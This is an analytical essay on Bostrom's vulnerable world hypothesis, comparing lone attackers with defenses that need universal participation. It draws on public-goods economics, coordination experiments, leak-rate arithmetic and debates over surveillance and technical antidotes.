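# Unilateral harm versus universal defense in the vulnerable world hypothesis

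## Why one attacker is enough and most defenses need everyone

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. In one version of the danger, a cheap and powerful technology reaches so many people that the few who want to destroy civilization can do it. One person or a small group is then enough for an attack, but defense seems to require almost everyone, because every state has to police its territory, every supplier of dangerous materials has to check its customers, or every possible target has to be able to withstand the attack. Economists have studied the same asymmetry since the 1980s by asking how separate efforts combine into shared protection, and a simple probability calculation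 shows how severe it can become.

### The hypothesis and its terms

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray (moderately harmful, or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it holds that further development will sooner or later produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

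The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. Their surveillance and interception are not good enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out a forbidden act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Most people pursue money, status or comfort, but a few would "destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves", out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

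A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom describes three other types. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states have incentives to cause the devastation. In Type-2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident.

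"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

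Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the destructive method, and it closes if technology later makes it practical to stop the damage. Bostrom doubts that such a defense will always exist or arrive in time, so he turns to universal surveillance and stronger global governance as the general remedy. Whether a technical defense could replace these measures depends largely on how many actors must take part in it.

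### Sum, weakest link, best shot

A public good, in economics, is something that benefits everyone in a group once it exists, including those who paid nothing toward it. The standard treatment assumes that contributions simply add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they can combine in other ways, and that the rule of combination decides whose contribution matters. If each of n members contributes an amount x, the quantity X that everybody then enjoys may follow any of these rules:

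- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The strength of a city wall may depend on the total labor that goes into it.
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The wall has an uneven height, and attackers come over at the lowest point.
- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). The city has several walls, one inside another, and only the highest matters.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so a citizen gains no extra protection by building higher than the lowest of their neighbors' dikes.

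Real cases often fall between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, describes some of them by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum. A weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on the rest produces the weakest link. If the weights decline gradually, every contribution counts, but the smallest count most. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, call such goods "weaker-link" and use "better-shot" for goods where larger contributions count more.

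In a threshold problem, the good is secure once enough actors contribute, though not necessarily all, as when enough people are vaccinated that a disease can no longer spread. If each actor either takes part or stays out, weakest-link, best-shot and threshold problems can all be described by k, the minimum number of the n actors who must take part for the good to exist. When k equals n, the problem is a weakest-link problem, which any one actor can ruin; when k equals 1, it is a best-shot problem, which any one actor can solve; and values in between are thresholds. A technology that lowered k from n to 1 would let one government do what had required every government on earth. Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's rules to defense economics, where alliances, counter-terrorism and the control of weapon proliferation call for very different policies depending on which rule holds.

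### Who sets the level

Knowing how efforts combine does not yet tell us how much effort people will make. The economist Hal Varian took that up for computer systems whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives each actor i a benefit vᵢ if the system works and a cost cᵢ for every unit of effort xᵢ. The probability P that the system works rises with the combined effort F, with diminishing returns. Each actor chooses effort to maximize

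P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. It follows that each actor has a preferred level of protection, the one it would pay for if it were alone, and that this level rises with the ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ.

Under the sum rule, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost builds up to its own preferred level of protection. Everyone else then already has more protection than they would have provided for themselves, so they contribute nothing. The best-shot rule also produces one supplier and many free riders. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free ride, because anyone who does less than the others lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. Exceeding the lowest effort adds no protection, so each actor matches the others only up to its own preferred level, and the actor with the lowest ratio sets the level for the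 whole group.

Adding actors has opposite effects on the two kinds of problem. As more actors are drawn from the same varied population, the keenest will tend to be keener and the most reluctant more reluctant. Varian concludes that systems become more reliable as the group grows under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule, though the effect disappears if all the actors are identical. A defense that needs every state depends on whichever state cares least or finds the effort most burdensome. Bostrom describes a state that governs itself well but refuses continuous surveillance because it values personal freedom or has a constitutional right to privacy. In Varian's terms, it may value survival as much as its neighbors do but face a higher c. Bostrom writes that even one such refusal would be unacceptable if a single malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions.

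A best-shot problem can also go wrong, because the lone supplier weighs only its own benefit, v, and so supplies less than would be best for the group. The most motivated actor may also not be the one with the lowest costs. Someone must have both the ability and a sufficient reason to act. Under Varian's legal remedies, a sum-rule problem only requires holding liable whichever actor can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, while a weakest-link problem requires a standard of due care for every party.

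Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Failure now depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the outcome depends on which side has the smaller ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is smaller, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker out. If the attacker's ratio is smaller, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. This is a simple version of the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing or withstanding it. Members of the apocalyptic residual are hard to deter in this model because they place an enormous value on success and cheap technology keeps their costs low, so raising those costs a little will not make them quit.

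### Does the island really need everyone?

Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that Hirshleifer's island example overlooks a worried owner's option to build a dike around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbor. In Brooks's version, two owners each hold half of a square island, so each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square. An owner who wants to be safe whatever the neighbor does must also build along the internal boundary, which makes three sides. The neighbor can then rely on that internal wall and build only two. Separate protection therefore takes five sides of dike in total, against four if the owners cooperate.

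Cooperation is cheaper on Brooks's island, but it is optional, because an owner with a ring dike can stay dry even if the neighbors flood. I think this objection matters more for the vulnerable world hypothesis than its modest setting suggests, because it separates two reasons for saying that a defense "needs everyone". Sometimes protection really is indivisible, but sometimes people have just assumed that the wall must run along the coast. Hardening, which means making targets able to withstand an attack, is the equivalent of the ring dike, since a hardened building or machine protects its owner even if others do nothing. However, owners must duplicate each other's defenses, and those who cannot afford their own remain exposed.

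### Weakest links in the laboratory

According to Varian, a weakest-link group can settle at any common level of effort from zero up to the level its most reluctant member prefers. Everyone is better off at the top of that range, and Hirshleifer expected groups to end up there. The best-known test of this prediction is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the design in full in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

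Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. After every round the experimenters announced the lowest choice in the group. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's minimum, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

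Effort in the large groups collapsed even though no player had any reason to want the group to fail. Choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of the players had dropped to the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent were at the highest level by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest level within five rounds, despite their recent success. In pairs, 90 per cent of the players who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while the choices of those who got a new partner every round showed no clear trend.

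The payoffs show why group size matters so much. If a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to do the same, choosing 7 pays better on average only if the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner need only be more likely than not to choose 7. With 15 others acting independently, each must be about 95.5 per cent likely to choose it, since 0.955 to the 15th power is roughly one half. A player can therefore rationally choose 1 even when each of the others will probably choose 7.

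Later work makes the collapse look less inevitable. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that several teams replicated the collapse, but that players can often avoid it if they can communicate, if effort costs less, if the group is smaller, or if it starts small and grows slowly. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested all three rules and found strong support for the theory when players moved in turn, but only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal when they moved simultaneously. Two decades after the first experiments, Cornes and Hartley judged from the evidence then available that Hirshleifer's expectation had failed as a general prediction.

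These remedies give some hope for agreements among states, which can talk, monitor each other and begin with a small club. They do much less about the apocalyptic residual. Every player in the laboratory earned more when the minimum rose. Talking helps people with that shared interest who doubt that others will do their part, but it gives someone who wants a catastrophe no reason to help prevent it.

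### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that N attempts at mass destruction take place in a year and that each has the same chance f, the leak rate, of getting past the defense. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is

(1 − f)ᴺ

When f × N is small, the yearly risk of at least one success is close to f × N. Bostrom writes in a note that when many actors each have some independent probability of taking an action, the probability that somebody takes it approaches 1 as the number of actors grows.

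The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has counted the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, and one in a million of eight billion people is 8,000. If each of them tries once a year, N is 8,000. To keep the yearly risk of at least one success under 1 per cent, f can be no more than about 1.3 in a million, so defenses must stop all but about one attempt in 800,000. A police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would be extraordinary by any present standard, but it would still let through about eight a year. Even a 1 per cent yearly risk compounds to about 63 per cent over a century.

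Difficulty changes the result more than anything else. If only some people have the skill to make an attempt, and the willing are as common among them as among everyone else, then:

| People with the skill | Attempts a year | Leak rate for a yearly risk of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 1.3 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

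A leak rate of 1 in 1,000 is still hard to achieve, but it is 800 times the rate allowed for the whole world. This is why Bostrom sees value in screening laboratory staff during the first years of a dangerous biological technique, while only specialists can use it.

Even if changing people's motives halved the apocalyptic residual, and with it the number of willing attackers (N), Bostrom estimates that the total risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be. One person might be able to kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving N changes it by only about a third of an order of magnitude, so if 8,000 attackers would be enough, 4,000 probably would be too.

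Coverage, the share of people, suppliers, buildings or machines to which a defense applies, limits how much protection any improvement in f can provide. If a tenth of the world's population lives outside the system, 800 attempts a year meet no opposition, however good the policing is elsewhere. Even if 99 of every 100 of those attempts fail through incompetence or bad luck, eight succeed. If every unopposed attempt succeeded and policing were perfect everywhere else, keeping the yearly risk to 1 per cent would require an uncovered population of no more than about 10,000 people. Attackers can also move to places with weaker defenses. Bostrom notes that without global coordination in biosecurity, bad actors could "shop around" for lax regulation. If they did, the uncovered tenth would attract more than a tenth of the attempts.

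Inside the covered area, the structure of the problem favors defenders in one way. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, observe that intelligence agencies facing a given plot are in a best-shot position, because only one of them needs to uncover it. If three agencies each miss one plot in a hundred, and their misses are independent, all three miss one in a million, which would just meet the strictest target in the table. But independence is a strong assumption, because agencies that rely on the same informants or sensors tend to miss the same plots, and once one attacker finds a method that beats detection, others can copy it.

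Assuming one attempt per willing person per year probably overstates the rate, perhaps by a wide margin, because someone with enough hatred to attack may lack the patience or competence to try. But the rate is not zero. Bostrom points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and to Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

### Harm that adds up and harm that needs one success

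The formula gives the chance of at least one success. How much that matters depends on what one success does.

The first case is a weapon that destroys one city and kills a million people. It would take 1,200 successful attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. With 8,000 attempts a year, that would happen within a year only if at least 15 per cent succeeded. A defense that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would let through 80, killing 80 million people. That would be among the worst years in history, and 15 such years in a row would reach the threshold. Each improvement in the defense still saves cities in proportion, and protecting some cities is worthwhile even if others remain unprotected.

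The same defense, stopping 99 in 100 attacks, is almost worthless against a pathogen that spreads worldwide from one release and kills billions. With 80 expected successes a year, at least one is virtually certain. To keep the yearly risk of devastation at 1 per cent, the leak rate has to be more than 100,000 times lower than the 15 per cent at which the city-destroying weapon crosses the threshold. The gap is so large because one release of the pathogen is enough to cross that threshold, while the weapon's harm has to add up over many attacks.

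Bostrom compares two imagined technologies that each require five semi-skilled people and a year of work. The first produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world, and it might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability. The second produces a biological agent that can kill billions from one point of release, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably not last more than a few years. A technology can therefore qualify as Type-1 by making either moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. When the harm adds up across separate attacks, hundreds of people who have never met can each destroy one city without a common plan.

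A partial technical defense still reduces additive harm, but single-success harm has to be prevented almost perfectly everywhere, unless hardening keeps the first success from reaching everyone else. A population that can block transmission, for example, has in effect made the harm additive.

### What to ask of each case

The cases below range from an imagined world of easy nuclear bombs to nuclear material and missiles, smallpox and polio, synthetic DNA, engineered pandemics, software flaws and advanced AI. The main question in each is whether a purely technical defense let a single capable actor solve a problem that would otherwise have needed everyone's cooperation. A purely technical defense is a device, substance or design that protects without new laws, policing or agreement among states. We can divide the main question into four smaller ones.

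1. **Who must act?** The answer may be every state, every supplier, every owner of a target, some sufficient share of them, or just one. A defense may also need one actor to invent it and billions to install it, which makes it a best-shot problem at the first stage and something close to a weakest-link problem at the second.
2. **What happens if one does not?** The gap may expose only the holdout, as with a ring dike, or it may expose everybody. This depends both on how the defense works and on whether the harm is additive.
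3. **What did technology change?** It may have reduced the number of people able to attack, the leak rate, the damage from a success, or the number of actors the defense requires. It may also have lowered the cost of taking part while leaving the need for universal participation in place.
4. **Who had the power to deploy it?** A company that can ship a product to its own customers has a different kind of power from a state that can compel others. Bostrom allows that one dominant superpower might impose a stabilizing scheme on the world in an emergency, but observes that an actor strong enough to do so would already amount to a form of global governance. That would be a political solution, even if the superpower used technology to enforce it.

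## Easy nuclear bombs and universal surveillance

In the first case, Bostrom illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability by imagining an alternative history in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from common materials. He then considers everything the authorities might plausibly try. They have no scarce ingredient to guard and no known defense against the explosion, so the scenario shows how much would depend on policing if technology offered no help.

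### Szilard's discovery

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which powers reactors and bombs. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way.

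Szilard tries secrecy first. Few physicists will stop publishing at his request unless he gives the reason, and giving it spreads the secret. Either way, physics soon advances enough for any inventive science student to make the discovery.

Szilard then turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and together they convince President Roosevelt of the danger. If the government manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, and the Supreme Court allows it, the government cannot explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed researchers wonder what was so dangerous. Some of them work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and somebody who opposes the ban publishes the method. Even if no American talked, scientists abroad would discover the method themselves.

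The remaining option is confiscation, which the public would probably support after the first few cities were destroyed. But no civilization can give up metal. The authorities could outlaw glass, but fragments would remain scattered across the landscape for years. They could also seize batteries, but people would hide some. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who only wanted to see what would happen would go on destroying cities. In the better outcome, the survivors would leave the cities and live without electricity or glass, under a regime of informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions. In the worse one, factions would fight nuclear civil wars until nobody could build a bomb. Even then, the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and electric current.

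The energy in a real nuclear bomb costs little. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. The American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. The obstacle to building a bomb was getting the nuclear material, which governments can guard. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, believed that anyone who had the plutonium could improvise the rest of a crude bomb.

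### One city or billions of people

Besides the bulky bomb and the pathogen described earlier, Bostrom imagines a bomb that is far easier to make.

| Scenario | Effort | Result of one success | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person, one afternoon | A portable thermonuclear bomb, enough for one city | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | One bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
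| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Billions of deaths | Yes |

The two nuclear scenarios differ in the effort required and in explosive power, but in both a single success destroys one city at most. The pathogen is the only case in which one success is enough to devastate civilization.

Nuclear bombs that were very easy to make would devastate civilization only if hundreds of people used them, which Bostrom expects would happen. If one person in a million were willing to use one, a metropolitan area of ten million people would have about ten such people. The number could grow after the first attack, because everyone would then know that one person could destroy a city. But the early attacks would serve as warnings, and the surviving cities would have some time to act on them. A pathogen that kills billions from one release might give no such warning.

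### Why the usual remedies fall short

Each standard response to a dangerous technology helps against some threats, but Bostrom finds none that works in general. Halting technological progress would require inventors almost everywhere to stop work, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy slows the spread of an idea but does not stop other people from coming up with it. Scientists also have little practice at secrecy, and when some tried to withhold avian flu research, the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

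Restricting materials works well if the ingredients are rare, but not if they are already everywhere. Deterrence fails against members of the apocalyptic residual who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Caution by one inventor or one government does almost nothing about a Type-1 vulnerability, because somebody less cautious will have the same technology. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure, and it can produce information useful to an attacker.

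Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. For example, suppose the residual is 8,000 people, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. The residual is large enough if the number needed is between 1 and 8,000, a range of 3.9 orders of magnitude. Cutting it to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. That is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or about 8 per cent of the range, which is consistent with Bostrom's estimate. If one attacker is enough, only reducing the residual to zero would help.

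### The High-tech Panopticon

The High-tech Panopticon is Bostrom's picture of preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual. The name comes from a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate.

In Bostrom's imagined surveillance system, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom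 chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways a government could use the system.

Bostrom calculates that if the price of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and he suggests that savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it. That price is 1.6 cents an hour. The American Civil Liberties Union (2025) put the cost of having Google's Gemini model analyze video at roughly 10 cents an hour. Round-the-clock analysis would therefore cost about $880 a year, six times Bostrom's figure, not counting tags, storage or officers. A system that sent only unusual moments to a large model would be cheaper. Some of the hardware is already in place. In a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google counted about 70 million surveillance cameras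 in the United States as of 2018.

Whether such a system would catch an attacker depends on the weapon. Police need enough time between the start of preparations and the attack, and the preparations must look different from innocent activity. Somebody assembling a bomb from glass, metal and a battery might look much like somebody repairing a lamp. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the world had 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one person in 10,000.

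States also could not put off building the Panopticon until they saw the danger, because it would take many years to build. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, which would leave hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the Panopticon in advance and leaving most of it switched off, and he concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

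### The state that refuses and the superpower that insists

The Panopticon lowers the leak rate only in countries that run it. The danger that a country's refusal poses to others depends on the weapon. In a world of easy nuclear bombs, the holdout would endanger its own cities first, and its neighbors could search travelers and cargo at the border, though a portable bomb might get through. A pathogen that spreads around the world from one release could cross borders without being smuggled, so a single unpoliced country would leave every other country exposed. Bostrom compares a state that refuses surveillance, however well it governs itself otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Effective global governance would compel it to take part.

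The dominant superpower mentioned earlier could achieve stabilization faster by imposing it on everyone else. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, its means would not have to be fully legitimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes seriously the possibility that one country or coalition could become much more powerful than all the others combined and act as a de facto world government.

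A single capable actor would be doing what had seemed to require every government on earth, so this resembles the solution to a best-shot problem. However, the superpower would only remove the need for other states to consent. It would still have to monitor people in every territory, and it would do so by force and policing. The scheme would not protect anyone the way a vaccine or a strong wall does. Having the most powerful weapon is not always enough either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

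### What Bostrom concedes to technology

Bostrom says that an affordable technical defense would remove the vulnerability, but adds that such a defense may be impossible against nuclear weapons. In that case, the world would stay vulnerable as long as people had the knowledge and industry to make the bombs.

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage work on outbreak monitoring, air filtration and the detection of secret weapons programs. Small shifts in timing can matter a lot. If a new technique carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defense is ready, having the defense ready a month earlier avoids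 about one percentage point of risk.

One laboratory or funder can speed up a protective invention without anyone's permission, so this half of the strategy is close to a best-shot problem. Slowing down a dangerous invention is a weakest-link problem, because every competent laboratory has to hold back and any one that continues can produce it.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) stresses that a defense must be "fully fielded" to work, not just invented. Unless people can be vaccinated in advance, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them, all before the disease takes hold. The next attack may then need a different remedy. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection because its benefits go largely to people who do not pay for it, and suggests that taxes on dangerous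 technologies might correct some of this.

Bostrom also doubts that speed is always enough. Some technologies may still favor destruction over defense even after civilization has developed nearly everything it ever could. Narrower measures, such as closer supervision of biological laboratories, protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a similar reason for pessimism about relying on defensive acceleration: the defenses would have to be good enough in every relevant domain.

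### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are already becoming more dangerous, which people who worry about Type-1 vulnerabilities often assume. He has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

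This is decent evidence against mass destruction steadily becoming easier, but much weaker evidence against a sudden jump, which is what the urn is meant to represent. Nielsen recalls William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry and predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coat. Ordinary fires go out in carbon dioxide, so the inhabitants would have almost no experience of fire and no reason to fear it. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and once chemists had learned to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, anyone could start a fire that spread across the sands. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry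 holds, this would be a vulnerable world whose history contained no warning. The example also weakens the argument that any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance, because a person who understands the chemistry can search for dangerous arrangements of matter much faster than they would arise at random.

Hanson's other objection is that "bad cases make bad law". People can use unlikely but extreme scenarios to argue for more governance or for less, and the two kinds are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he writes that the hypothesis supports surveillance roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. The flat trend should lower that probability somewhat, and so reduce the sacrifices worth making now.

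### Antidotes

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok (2022) grants for the sake of argument that the urn holds black balls, and points out that one invention can make another less dangerous. Cheap vaccines, protective equipment or engineered immunity could defeat bioterrorism. Blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles that let people live far apart, could reduce the harm from easy nuclear bombs. If every black ball has at least one such antidote, drawing many balls at once helps because the antidote is more likely to arrive before or with the danger. Drawing quickly also helps because it shortens the wait for an antidote that comes later.

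How much speed helps depends on how dangerous the wait is. If the yearly chance of devastation is h and the antidote takes T years, the chance of surviving until it arrives is

(1 − h)ᵀ

If h, the yearly chance of destruction, is 2 per cent and a defence takes 30 years to arrive, civilization has a 55 per cent chance of surviving until then. Doubling the pace of invention cuts the wait to 15 years and raises that chance to 74 per cent. With h at 50 per cent, the same doubling raises it from one in a billion to one in 33,000. Faster progress therefore works well against dangers that civilization could live with for decades, but poorly against easy nuclear bombs. Tabarrok recognizes that if a black ball destroys everyone at once, an antidote can help only if it arrives no later than the danger.

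Defenders may have a head start. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) observes that new technologies tend to be expensive at first and become cheaper, so large organizations can use the newest ones before small groups can afford them. Its example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, but deploying them also took a lot of money and coordination among many people.

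Bostrom could reply that Tabarrok's examples are not black balls. If the masks and vaccines that people would use anyway can stop a pathogen, the pathogen does not make devastation extremely likely, so it was never a Type-1 vulnerability. This reply is right about the definition, but it doesn't show how many such technologies exist, and Bostrom allows that a later invention can close a vulnerability.

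The remaining dispute is a factual one about whether each danger has an antidote that would arrive in time and reach enough people. Tabarrok infers from the rarity of black balls, at most about one for every 500 million white ones, that there are almost certainly enough antidotes for all of them. But a large supply of inventions does not guarantee that one of them will counter a given danger, and eight decades after Hiroshima nobody has a cheap way to protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it. Many people would also have to adopt the antidotes to easy nukes. Like the ring dike on Brooks's island, a blast-resistant building protects only its own occupants, and a city becomes a poor target only after most of its people have moved away.

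### Looking into the urn

*Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (Ćirković, 2025) offers two additions to Bostrom's proposals, each based on a doubt about his model. The first doubt is that random draws from an urn are a crude picture of invention, because each technology grows out of earlier ones through testing and refinement that people can trace. A car owner who knows nothing about engines may think any part could fail at any moment, but a mechanic has a mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to wear out. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in a similar way, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that they can find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

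Bostrom suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their color, which would give people some idea of which technologies are black balls before they develop them. Good predictions would make differential development much easier. They would also bring back Szilard's dilemma, since attackers could use the same predictions as policymakers. And everyone able to develop a black-ball technology would still have to refrain from doing so.

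Ćirković also doubts that the apocalyptic residual is fixed. He argues that totalitarianism drives some people into it, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance that slid into tyranny could therefore create more of the attackers it was meant to stop. This is plausible, but the worked example above suggests the effect would be limited. Halving a residual of 8,000 removes about 8 per cent of the risk there, so doubling it would add only about as much. An effective surveillance system could offset that increase. For the same reason, deradicalization, which Ćirković recommends, would reduce the risk only modestly.

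### Friendly worlds and safer surveillance

Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and thinks many people in science and technology assume the friendly end without arguing for it. In a friendly world, governments can ban harmful products such as leaded gasoline and leave basic research alone, but in a vulnerable world, open-ended basic research might itself become too dangerous at some point.

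No experiment can decide between the two views, because both are about all possible future technologies. The danger of any one technology also depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials, and whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on its hosts' immune systems.

Nielsen is reluctant to accept the Panopticon but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while protecting liberty at least as well as present arrangements do. "Provably" here means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. Nielsen is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about its customers than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet has done them relatively little harm. Most existing surveillance systems also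 have little outside oversight and no effective competition, so there should be plenty of room for improvement. Bostrom's similar idea, "structured transparency", would require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate and would show each decision-maker only what they needed.

Neither has a working design. A working design could make more states willing to take part, but it would not change the number that have to. In Varian's terms, the loss of privacy is most of the cost for a country that refuses surveillance on principle, so technology that reduced this loss could raise the level of protection the most reluctant country would accept.

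### The danger of despotism

Bostrom grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. He also warns that if a bad ideology took hold in a world government, there might be no rival left to show a better way. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for surveillance and global governance, but does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

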